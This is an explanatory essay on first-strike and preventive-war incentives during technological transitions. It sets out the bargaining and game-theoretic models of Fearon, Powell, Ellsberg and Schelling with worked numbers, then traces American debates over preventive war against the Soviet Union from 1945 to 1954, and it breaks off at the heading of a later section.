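# First-Strike Pressures When a Powerful New Technology Arrives

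## Why a new weapon can make waiting look dangerous

First-strike pressure is the pull leaders feel towards attacking early when waiting looks more dangerous than fighting. It can arise between any two armed rivals, but strategists have worried about it most when a powerful technology was new, as with the atomic bomb after 1945, the long-range bombers and missiles of the 1950s, the missile defences that the United States planned in the 1980s, and more recently cyber weapons and advanced artificial intelligence. At such times, one state may hold a weapon that its rival lacks, or both may hold early versions that a surprise attack could destroy. The transition period lasts from a technology's first appearance until rivals have it, understand it and have adapted to it. A common view is that this period is more dangerous than what follows.

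A state may fear that its rival will soon be stronger, and it may also fear that the rival will destroy its weapons before it can use them. Political scientists who study war as a failure of bargaining have done most to explain the fear of a stronger rival. The work on how the second fear can lead to a surprise attack is older. Economists at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, did most of it in the late 1950s.

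### Four terms

A state makes a preventive attack when no enemy attack is imminent but fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor while Iraq still had no nuclear weapon. A state makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. Governments often blur the distinction. American officials described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as pre-emption, though no Iraqi attack was imminent and the reasoning was preventive.

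Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use a weapon early because the enemy may destroy it, block it or make it useless if its owner waits. For example, a missile in Europe around 1960 might stand on a fixed, unprotected site, be slow to launch, and be within reach of Soviet bombers and rockets that could arrive without warning. An owner who waited to fire it might well lose the chance.

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide it. It depends on how much of a force would survive a counterforce strike, an attack on the enemy's weapons that is usually meant to prevent or weaken retaliation. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe against attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

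### A rival that will be stronger later

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons why rational leaders might fail to find one. The first is that each side hides its strength and resolve, and has reasons to bluff about them. The second, which matters more for new weapons, is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, so its rival may not believe the promises it makes today.

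An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Two states dispute something that yields a benefit every year. Today's benefit is worth 1, and all future benefits together are worth 9. One state is in decline and would win a war now with probability 0.7, but a later war with probability only 0.3. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 1.

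If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, the most that the rising state can hand over today is the whole of today's benefit, worth 1. After that the rising state is the stronger one and no promise holds it. The declining state can then expect roughly the share that its strength would win, 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, which brings the value of waiting to 3.7. It attacks. Put as a general test, war pays if

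(0.7 − 0.3) × 9 > (1 − 0.7) + 1.

The left side, 3.6, is what the state will lose as it declines. The right side, 1.3, is the loss from war, which adds the 0.3 of today's benefit that the state puts at risk by fighting for it to the 1 that the fighting destroys.

A permanent division that gave the declining state 65 per cent would leave both states better off than a war now. The declining state would get 6.5, and the rising state would get 3.5 instead of the 3 at most it could expect from fighting. But once the odds had shifted in its favour, the rising state would have every reason to break the agreement, and both states know this today.

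If the later probability is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the state loses (0.7 − 0.6) × 9 = 0.9 from the decline, which is less than 1.3. Waiting is then worth 1 + 5.4 = 6.4 and fighting is still worth 6, so the state waits. Fighting becomes the better choice when the later probability is below about 0.56.

The peaceful result depends on the assumption that the two sides will divide the future exactly in proportion to their strength. In Fearon's model, the rising state demands as much as its rival will accept. With the same numbers, waiting is then worth about 5.5 to the declining state, which does better by going to war even if its odds fall only from 0.7 to 0.6. If the declining state makes the offers, it keeps more and has more reason to wait. So whether a mild decline leads to war depends on which side has more bargaining power, but the drop to 0.3 leads to war either way.

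Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized this to say that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the states care a great deal about the future, the declining state fights when the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − *d*), exceeds *d*. If war would destroy a tenth of the stake, a sudden drop of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy a third, the drop must exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half, no drop is large enough to make war worthwhile.

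The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. A drop from 0.7 to 0.3 in one step easily exceeds the 11-point threshold, but the same drop in twenty steps of two points each never does, because small concessions at each step can satisfy the stronger side. A war against a state with second-strike capability would destroy far more than half of what most governments care about, so the motive for preventive war should be strongest before the rival has that capability and weaken sharply afterwards.

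In Fearon's argument, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It need not expect an attack or think the rival wicked, and the problem remains even when each side understands the other perfectly. Fearon's example is Germany and Russia before 1914. German leaders feared that Russian power would keep growing, and that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans until Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, broke up. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon does not think the preventive motive produced the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia, but the fear of decline made them more willing to take the risk that it would not.

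By the same reasoning, a rising state that can give away or limit the sources of its new strength may have an interest in doing so to avoid being attacked. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. A state can do the same with a technology only if others can see that it has kept its word.

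### An enemy that may strike first

A state may have reason to strike pre-emptively even if it is not in long-term decline. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, explained the choice in a talk to the American Economic Association. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) describes a leader who can either wait or strike. A leader who strikes faces the consequences of starting a war. Waiting is a gamble because it brings peace only if the enemy also waits. Otherwise, the enemy strikes first.

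A leader might value peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100 (these numbers are also invented). If the leader believes the enemy will attack with probability *q*, waiting is worth −100*q* and striking is worth −60, so striking looks better once *q* exceeds 0.6. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". In general, it is the gap in value between peace and striking first, divided by the gap between peace and being struck first.

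The threshold depends on how bad a war is for the side that starts it. If a first strike would destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons, so that the side striking first suffers a loss of only 20, the threshold drops to 0.2. A leader who put the chance of an enemy attack at one in four would then strike, even though the leader thought peace was three times as likely. If the enemy could retaliate almost as heavily after being hit, so that the loss from striking first is 95, the threshold rises to 0.95, and only near-certainty of an enemy attack would justify striking first. In all three cases, peace is by far the best outcome for both sides.

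A state therefore protects itself by making its own weapons hard to destroy, which raises its enemy's threshold for attacking. Ellsberg recommended replacing exposed weapons with Polaris missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and missiles in hardened or mobile launchers, because these can survive an attack without making their owner much better at starting one. He warned that with exposed weapons, an attack could look like a rational response even to the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

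The exposed missiles in Europe show how adding to a state's forces can make it less safe. A well-planned Soviet strike would have destroyed most of them, so they would have added little to American retaliation, but they would have done great damage in an American first strike. For Soviet leaders, being struck first would have become worse, while striking first would have stayed about the same. If the loss from being struck first rises from 100 to 150, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The United States would also have had more to gain from striking first, which lowers the American threshold too and gives Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack.

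Peace can also lose value. Ellsberg writes that losses in a limited war, foreign policy failures and uprisings at home could make the absence of all-out war look bad. If a crisis lowers the value of peace from 0 to −30, the original threshold of 0.6 falls to about 0.43, even if nobody's weapons change.

Ellsberg did not treat these figures as measurements, and described the framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". In the 1980s, analysts were still using a similar comparison of striking first with being struck. They built an index on it to gauge first-strike stability, the condition in which neither side thinks the other has reason to strike first in a crisis.

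Two states in this position may be unable to settle their quarrel, because neither can credibly promise not to attack. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff to hold them to a promise. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings help people cooperate in many other settings, but not here, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed.

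The same point can be shown with two sides dividing a stake. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and that each side's losses from war equal a tenth of the stake. Each side can then expect 0.6 of the stake from attacking first, so each needs at least 0.6 to keep the peace, but those shares add up to more than the whole. In general, no settlement is self-enforcing when the advantage of going first, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, is greater than the two sides' combined losses from war, here 0.2. Powell shows that this is another case of the commitment problem, because a state that holds back from a first strike gives the advantage of striking first to its rival, which is a sudden shift in power.

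Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has ever been so large that one side would always want to attack, whatever the two had agreed. Even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the advantage of attacking, they did not reason this way. They could hardly have done so, since they had been at peace with the same military technology until then. Fearon concludes more modestly that first-strike advantages shrink the range of possible settlements, so bluffing or an awkward dispute is more likely to lead to war. The argument from past peace works well for armies and railways that had existed for decades, but it is much weaker for a new weapon, because the rivals have no record of living safely with it.

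### Fear of the other side's fear

Ellsberg's calculation starts from a state's belief about what its enemy will do. If the enemy reasons the same way, its chance of attacking depends on what it thinks the first state will do, and so on without end. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, examines this problem.

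Schelling begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content if the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects to be shot. It seems that a temptation to shoot, too small to matter alone, could grow with each step of this reasoning until somebody fires. Schelling asked whether that could happen to two people who calculate correctly.

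The first model is a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident, and both sides know both chances. If that chance is 0.2 for each side, trying to hold back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both try to hold back. If it is 0.8, trying to hold back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack and end up with 0. Attacking becomes the better choice when the chance for each side rises above 0.5.

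Below the limit, each side can see that the other has no sufficient reason to attack, so fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the risk. Above it, attack is certain, with no intermediate outcome. Schelling also tried an unequal case, with chances of 0.8 and 0.2. The steadier side attacks in self-defence, and the erratic side, which would have preferred peace, attacks because it can see this coming. A state may therefore gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, much as a business partner might pay for a padlock that the other partner cannot afford.

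If the players move in turn, the result is still all-or-nothing, but the chance of an accident builds up over all the turns still to come. At 5 per cent a turn, it passes 50 per cent after fourteen turns, so a player who can see that far ahead attacks at the first opportunity.

The spiral that Schelling had described in words appeared when fear changed the likelihood of an attack without anybody deciding on one, but not when players simply chose whether to attack. Nerves can have this effect. If the householder's hand shakes and the burglar sees it, both become more likely to fire. Schelling thought a committee could do the same if votes for war increased with the perceived danger, and chance decided who turned up to vote. The version that mattered most for nuclear strategy involves warning systems. A radar operator may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking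 aircraft. A side that fears an attack will set its system to miss fewer aircraft, which makes it more likely to launch its bombers in response to a seagull. The enemy then has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same direction.

Whether the process stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. An initial one-point rise on one side then grows to about 1.3 points and stops. If each side reacts by more than a full point, both chances keep rising. Schelling's general condition for the process to stop is that the two reactions, multiplied together, come to less than one. One side's chance of a mistaken attack can also fall when the other's rises, because an enemy on high alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would do the attacker more harm.

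The players in Schelling's second model may not be fully rational. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) traces the model's mathematics to the models of national income that Schelling built as a young economist, in which nobody tries to outwit anyone else. Each side minimises its expected losses but assumes that the other's setting will stay where it is, even as that setting keeps moving. On this reading, Schelling got the spiral by removing foresight. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) analyses games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage, and identifies four general conditions that ensure this stability. Fearon reports that Powell flatly rejected the idea of such a spiral between rational adversaries.

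Part of Schelling's result survives the objection. In another version of the warning-system model, each side knows how the other's system works but cannot see how it is set, and must choose its own setting once. Players with full foresight immediately choose the settings where the step-by-step process would have ended. There is no spiral, but both systems are still too sensitive, and the risk of war by mistake is higher than either side wants. Both sides would be better off if they made their systems less sensitive together. Schelling calculated that if the two sides had identical systems and were equally prone to deliberate attack, the best arrangement might be to have no warning systems at all. An agreement to reduce sensitivity is hard to verify, because the setting is largely a matter of how long a commander will wait to be sure, which inspectors cannot see.

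### What is different about the years of arrival

None of these mechanisms belongs only to new technology. Four features of a transition period are said to make them worse.

The most direct reason is an expected shift in power. A state's economy may take decades to overtake its rival's, but a new weapon can change the odds of a war within a few years, and intelligence services may see the change coming. Powell's condition depends on the size and speed of the shift. Powell also describes states bargaining over territory that is itself a source of strength. They can settle piece by piece without a war if each piece shifts the odds only slightly, but bargaining can break down over a piece that shifts them sharply, such as one with a mountain pass. A weapon that either works or does not is like the pass because it can also shift the odds sharply. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*,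 an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of war then.

First-generation forces also tend to be exposed, because the first task is to get a weapon to work, and making it survive an attack comes later. Until then there may be few weapons, at sites the enemy knows. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, made this argument about American bombers in the 1950s, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has made it about new nuclear states in general. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, summarises three dangers that Sagan stresses, two of which arise from forces that an enemy can destroy. One is that, while a state is building its force, a rival may attack the nuclear facilities before it is too late, an idea that Sagan thinks appeals particularly to military officers. The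 other is that, once the state has a force, it might not survive in a crisis. In Ellsberg's terms, this is when the enemy's threshold is nearest to 0.2.

When a weapon is new, either nobody knows what it will do in a war or each side knows something different. Fearon's account of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how differences in knowledge can matter even without a new weapon. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even, provided that it attacked at once. These estimates could not both be right, because the two sides' chances of winning added up to more than 1. Japan's leaders knew how far a decade of reform had improved their largely untested army, but most Europeans did not. Japan's leaders could not resolve this disagreement by talking, because Russia would have had no reason to believe them, and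 explaining how they meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A state with an untried weapon is in much the same position, since a convincing demonstration may teach the enemy how to counter it.

Ignorance can also discourage a first strike, because an attacker who is unsure whether it would work has a reason to hold back. Fearon notes that when a technology makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, war can become less attractive to states that care above all about survival. Of the four features, ignorance has the least predictable effect.

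Finally, rivals may lack rules for handling the new weapon and channels for explaining what they are doing with it. Wilson describes only a few faltering attempts in the 1950s to negotiate safeguards against surprise attack, while American bombers stood ready to take off on a radar alarm. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a press report that some bombers had already taken off on alarms caused by meteorites and birds. He asked his audience to imagine Soviet bombers taking off at the same moment, and the two fleets sighting each other over the Arctic, each concluding that the other had begun a war. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, raised a similar worry in a closed meeting that month. Both governments saw the danger, but they had no agreed way to tell each other that an alarm was false.

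Drawing on the contrast between the early and late Cold War, Powell (2003) cautions that the years after the Cuban missile crisis may be a poor guide to a crisis between the United States and a new nuclear state, or between two new nuclear states such as India and Pakistan.

### Why the later years may be no safer

There are reasons to doubt that a rivalry reliably grows safer as it ages. If only these features mattered, it would, because states would hide their weapons, learn what the weapons can do and agree on some rules.

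One of them, a cause of war described in Powell's 2006 article, requires no shift in power. Deterrence costs money for as long as the threat lasts, so a state may come to prefer one attempt to remove the threat over paying indefinitely to hold it off. If each side again holds half of a stake worth 10, a state that must spend 2 over the years to protect its 5 is left with 3. A war at even odds that costs 1 is worth 4, provided that the winner no longer needs the weapons. This motive grows stronger the longer the rivalry seems likely to last. It weakens if war would be ruinous, which is why second-strike capability matters here as well. But that capability needs upkeep, and even Wohlstetter, who believed that the nuclear balance could be made stable, thought that it would take a costly and continuing effort.

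Small risks also add up over time. In Schelling's game of alternating moves, a chance of accident that matters little in a short game becomes decisive in a long one, unless the chance per turn falls as the game goes on. A settled rivalry may well lower that chance through better warning and more experience. If it does not, fifty quiet years can carry more total risk than five tense ones. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in fifty years is about 39 per cent, while at 5 per cent a year, the chance over five years is about 23 per cent.

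The vulnerability of a country's forces is not removed once and for all. Some four decades into the nuclear age, specialists still worried about whether American and Soviet command systems could survive an attack. Missiles that survived would be of limited use if the order to fire them could not get through. Hermann, writing on US-Soviet crisis stability, notes that American defence budgets for 1985 to 1989 included a major commitment to upgrade command and communications, and that a future crisis might still bring increased risk.

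## The American atomic monopoly and the case for preventive war, 1945–1954

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own and knew that American cities would then be in danger. Few states have foreseen a shift in power so clearly. If expecting to lose a military advantage were enough to start a war, it should have started one in this case.

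Nobody knew when the American monopoly would end. The historian David Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. The United States still had the lead after that test, so attention moved to when the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to cripple the United States. In 1950 American officials expected that to happen by about 1954. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, expected American superiority to last until late in the period 1956–59. The best-known public calls for war, by a navy secretary and an air force general, came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

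### The arguments for war or an ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority to control atomic energy, and thought it would be too late to create one once both sides had the bomb. When Soviet leaders refused the American plan for such an authority, Russell argued that the West should press them to accept it by threatening war. In a May 1948 letter to an American, Walter Marseille, he expected that in a war the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe and the first atomic bombs would fall there, but he still wrote: "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

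Russell's position is disputed, partly because he gave different accounts of it. Newspapers reported his talk at Westminster School in November 1948 as a call for war, and he protested that it was not. In the early 1950s he denied ever having supported a preventive war, then told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that the charge was "entirely true". He explained that he had expected Soviet leaders to give way, but that a threat is useless unless one is prepared to carry it out. The philosopher Ray Perkins defends Russell as the advocate of a conditional threat, while Douglas Lackey is more critical. How much the two readings differ depends on how likely Stalin was to yield. Holloway's account suggests that he might not have, because he feared that the United States would use the bomb to extract concessions and became more stubborn in negotiations to avoid inviting further pressure. But Stalin never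 faced an explicit ultimatum, so Russell's expectation was not tested.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report commissioned by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, names Winston Churchill alongside Russell as an advocate of using the atomic monopoly before it ended. In October 1948 Churchill, then leader of the opposition, urged the Western nations to formulate their "just demands" while they had atomic power and the Soviet Union did not. He hoped for a settlement without bloodshed.

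The evidence about John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser on American nuclear weapons, is thinner. Popular accounts often quote him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quote comes from a February 1957 article in *Life* magazine, published after his death, which dated the remark to about 1950. Documents from his lifetime are hawkish but less extreme. In a 1951 letter, he called a total war with the Soviet Union very probable and urged the fastest possible rearmament. No known paper by von Neumann derives the call for an attack from game theory, though some writers present it as a result of the theory.

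The remark makes sense only if war is nearly certain. If a war now would do 60 units of harm and a later one, against a better-armed enemy, 100, Ellsberg's threshold is again 60 per cent, and waiting is better if the probability of a later war is lower than that. Anyone who assumed war was coming had no reason to wait even until tomorrow, but the dispute was over whether it was coming.

In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Days later General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in a newspaper interview, and the air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

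Gentile (2000) shows in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that Anderson's reasoning was more careful than his remarks in the interview. Anderson believed that most bombers sent against the United States would reach their targets, so the only real defence was to destroy the enemy's air power before it took off. In a survey of the bombing of Japan, written soon after the war, he had already argued that an enemy who builds a force meant to destroy America has committed an act of war, and by that definition destroying the force is self-defence.

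Similar ideas reached the president. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised the United States to revise its traditional definition of aggression, because offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence. The Joint Chiefs marked this advice for President Truman's attention and called the matter a political decision. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, drew attention to proposed legislation that would have required the president to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile points out that such retaliation would have meant a surprise attack.

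These proposals broaden the definition of pre-emption to include preventive war. If building a force counts as attacking, a state may strike years before its enemy is able to attack. The Soviet Union could have applied the same rule to American bombers. Many American officers assumed that the Soviet Union would open a war with a surprise attack on American cities, which gave them another reason to want to strike first.

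### Few bombs and a long war

The public did not know how few bombs the United States had. The government later declassified the American figures below. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, researchers who track nuclear arsenals.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
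| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have done at short notice. The historian David Rosenberg found that none of the 50 bombs of mid-1948 was assembled, that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and that only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs. The early war plans also relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India, so an attack would have needed other governments' consent.

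In 1948 the Joint Chiefs asked a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon what an atomic offensive would achieve. The plan it examined required 133 bombs for seventy Soviet cities, far more than the United States had that year. The committee reported in May 1949 that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union even if it went as planned. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people, but thought it might unite the population behind its government and would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The committee still thought an atomic offensive was the only way to do serious damage quickly, so it saw an advantage in starting one early once a war had begun.

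The Joint Chiefs built this finding into the war plan they approved in December 1949, code-named Offtackle. According to Holloway, the planners expected Soviet offensives in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and did not expect strategic bombing to halt them. The Western allies would be too weak to hold continental Europe, so they would try to keep Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from there, and eventually fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945. The fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that planners in Moscow expected much the same war.

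So a preventive war in 1949 would have meant losing Western Europe, which American policy aimed to protect, and then trying to reconquer it. By the time the United States had enough bombs to expect a quicker result, the Soviet Union had bombs too.

### What NSC 68 ruled out, and what it allowed

After the Soviet test, Truman asked for a review of American strategy. Officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department drafted the resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68* (1950). *NSC 68* is best known for its case for rapid rearmament, but it also considered three alternatives: continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, and going to war soon.

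The supporters of preventive war described in NSC 68 argued differently from Russell or Anderson. They said the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its full force only because that suited it. Some also argued that democracies could mobilise against the Soviet Union only under the pressure of war. NSC 68 called this second point "a powerful argument in the light of history" and proposed peacetime rearmament to prove it wrong.

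NSC-68 first objected to preventive war on military grounds. An atomic attack would be a heavy blow, but it would probably not make the Soviet government surrender or prevent its forces from dominating most of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would wreck the free institutions of Western Europe. NSC-68 also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that still more people in other countries would doubt that the war was just. Even if the United States won, it would find it hard to build a stable order afterwards and would be little closer to winning the contest of ideas.

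NSC 68 rejected preventive war but kept the option of pre-emption. It allowed the United States to strike first if it could show that a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, and it called for American forces to be ready to do so, because modern weapons had made the first blow more valuable. This made warning more important, since a mistaken belief that an attack was coming could start a war that the policy otherwise forbade.

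NSC 68 also noted that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into agreements, which ruled out Russell's ultimatum as well as Anderson's attack. It warned, however, that the idea of a surprise attack would return if the country became weak. It argued that if the United States chose isolation and the Soviet Union took over most of Europe and Asia, Americans might come to favour such an attack out of desperation.

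### Eisenhower's memorandum and the decisions of 1954

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953. The United States had tested its first hydrogen device two months earlier, and the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953. On 8 September Eisenhower sent a memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had proposed a new effort to reduce tensions. Eisenhower agreed that the effort was worth making and considered what would follow if it failed.

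Eisenhower reasoned that if Soviet leaders understood the new weapons and still refused international control, Americans would have to assume that the Soviets meant to use them. The United States would then need to be ready at every moment to do more damage than it suffered. This readiness would deter an attack, but if it had to continue indefinitely, the cost would drive the country either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In such circumstances, he wrote, the United States would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

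That passage is the most direct statement of the preventive argument by any American president, but it is conditional, and Eisenhower did not propose a war. He worried about the cost of holding off the Soviet Union indefinitely, which is the motive in Powell's account of costly deterrence. This differs from the usual fear of a stronger rival, since Eisenhower did not say that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States.

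The question came up again in May 1954, when, as Rosenberg recounts, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs briefed Eisenhower on whether the United States should deliberately bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this would go against the country's founding principles. In June Eisenhower asked a meeting of senior officers to imagine that they had destroyed the Soviet Union: "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" They would face a ruined territory stretching from central Germany to the Pacific, with no government and a starving population. In August he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

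In a memorandum of 23 June 1954, the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed another way to exploit American superiority. They advised the government to break off negotiations until Soviet conduct changed, and to convince Soviet leaders that further expansion would put their regime at risk. The West should formulate "their just demands", as Churchill had put it in 1948, and press them "while the United States still holds atomic superiority". At the National Security Council meeting on 24 November 1954, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that the chiefs could promise success in a war only until the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. They expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States merely went on reacting to Communist moves.

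Dulles replied that the plan would not solve the problem Radford had described, because pressure in Indochina, or even in China, would not slow the growth of the Soviet arsenal. Only action against the Soviet Union itself could do that, he argued, and it would mean war. When the National Security Council returned to the subject on 21 December, Dulles added that even if the United States managed to detach China and Eastern Europe from Moscow without a war, the Soviet Union would still have its bombs, and the Western alliance would probably have broken up in the process.

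Dulles had identified the flaw in every proposal for a tougher policy short of attack. Such a policy carried much of the danger of a preventive war but would not prevent the coming shift in power. An ultimatum over atomic control, as Russell had wanted, would at least have addressed that shift.

George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, told the same meeting that preventive war was "obviously out". Eisenhower did not defend the idea, but he returned to it when Humphrey suggested leaving India undefended, answering that the loss of India would force the United States to resort to preventive war.

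In December 1954, the National Security Council's planning staff wrote a draft policy stating that only agreement with Moscow or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and that neither the United States nor its main allies would accept starting such action. The draft called on Washington and its allies to rule out both preventive war and any "acts intended to provoke war". A bracketed passage, still unsettled, added that Soviet leaders might feel compelled to start a war first if they came to believe that America was bent on one. Eisenhower approved the final version, NSC 5501, in January 1955 with the rejection intact, and a Council policy paper from the end of the decade repeated it.

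### Why the United States held back

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) did much to show that preventive thinking extended beyond a few indiscreet officers. He found concern about the shifting balance throughout the government, and argued that it influenced policy even when nobody proposed an attack. In the winter of 1950–51, officials thought the West too weak for a general war and avoided widening the one in Korea, but they became more willing to risk escalation as rearmament took effect. In *War for Peace*, Buhite and Hamel (1990) examine preventive war as a question for American policy across the decade to 1955. The long span is useful because an explanation that fits 1948 may no longer apply by 1954.

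Military weakness explains well why the United States did not start a preventive war in the early years. It had 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, too few to force a quick surrender, and the Harmon committee doubted that 133 would be enough. Weakness explains much less about 1954, when the stockpile had passed 1,700, hydrogen bombs were available and Radford was promising success. Trachtenberg's evidence fits this pattern, since American caution was greatest when American forces were weakest. As those forces grew, the United States became more willing to take risks, but it did not decide to go to war.

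In 1949 the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, and by late 1954 Soviet bombs could devastate it as well. Allied governments therefore had good reason to oppose an American attack, and they controlled bases that it would have needed. Dulles and Humphrey both gave the loss of allies as a reason for restraint. The planning staff also believed that by late 1954 the Soviet Union could do serious damage to the United States. The risk of losing allies and Eisenhower's doubt that anyone could govern the ruins are probably the best-documented practical explanations for American restraint in 1953 and 1954.

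The role of morality is harder to judge. The Office of Net Assessment's report says moral aversion was probably the main reason for American restraint. Truman's memoirs support this view, dismissing the idea that war could prevent anything "except peace". But Gentile warns that Truman projected the deterrence policy of the 1950s onto earlier years, when military planners were thinking about how to win. Those planners were also ready to bomb cities, and some counted civilian suffering as a bonus. Yet Ridgway objected on principle, and NSC 68 insists that its moral points are no less important for being hard to measure.

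The United States never had the chance to fight a preventive war that it was sure to win with few losses. Its principles and its military interests were always both reasons not to attack, so nobody can tell from the record which it would have followed if they had conflicted.

### A window that was hard to use

Powell's test shows how Anderson and the Harmon committee could agree about the rise of Soviet power and still reach opposite conclusions about war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting would reduce America's chance of winning a war from 0.8 to 0.5, a drop of 30 percentage points. Anderson, in effect, expected a short war. If it destroyed only a tenth of what was at stake, the drop would be well above Powell's threshold of about 11 points, and the United States should have gone to war. If the war instead led to the loss of Western Europe and destroyed a third of what was at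 stake, the threshold would be 50 points, and the United States should have waited.

The obstacles to attacking also changed over time. Before 1950, the United States had too few bombs to win quickly. Later, the Soviet Union could hit back, first at America's allies and then at America. If there was a moment when the United States looked able to win quickly without heavy retaliation, it was around 1951 or 1952, and American officials spent much of that time worrying about their own weakness. A lead in a new weapon is most exclusive while the weapon is scarce and hard to deliver, so the leader may be least able to exploit its lead when its rival is furthest behind.

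The United States could also respond to its decline without fighting. It rearmed, built the hydrogen bomb and strengthened its alliances, so the Soviet arsenal grew without overtaking the American one. The commitment problem remained, since no Soviet promise about future conduct would have satisfied American leaders, but they came to think they could live with a rival they did not trust. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s leaders on both sides regarded nuclear war as unacceptable and knew that the other side did too. This reduced the fear that can lead a state to strike first.

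The danger of surprise remained. In its draft of December 1954, the planning staff foresaw a condition of "mutual deterrence", but only if the United States protected its bombers from a knockout blow, which it had not yet done.

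## Exposed bombers and early missiles, 1954–1962

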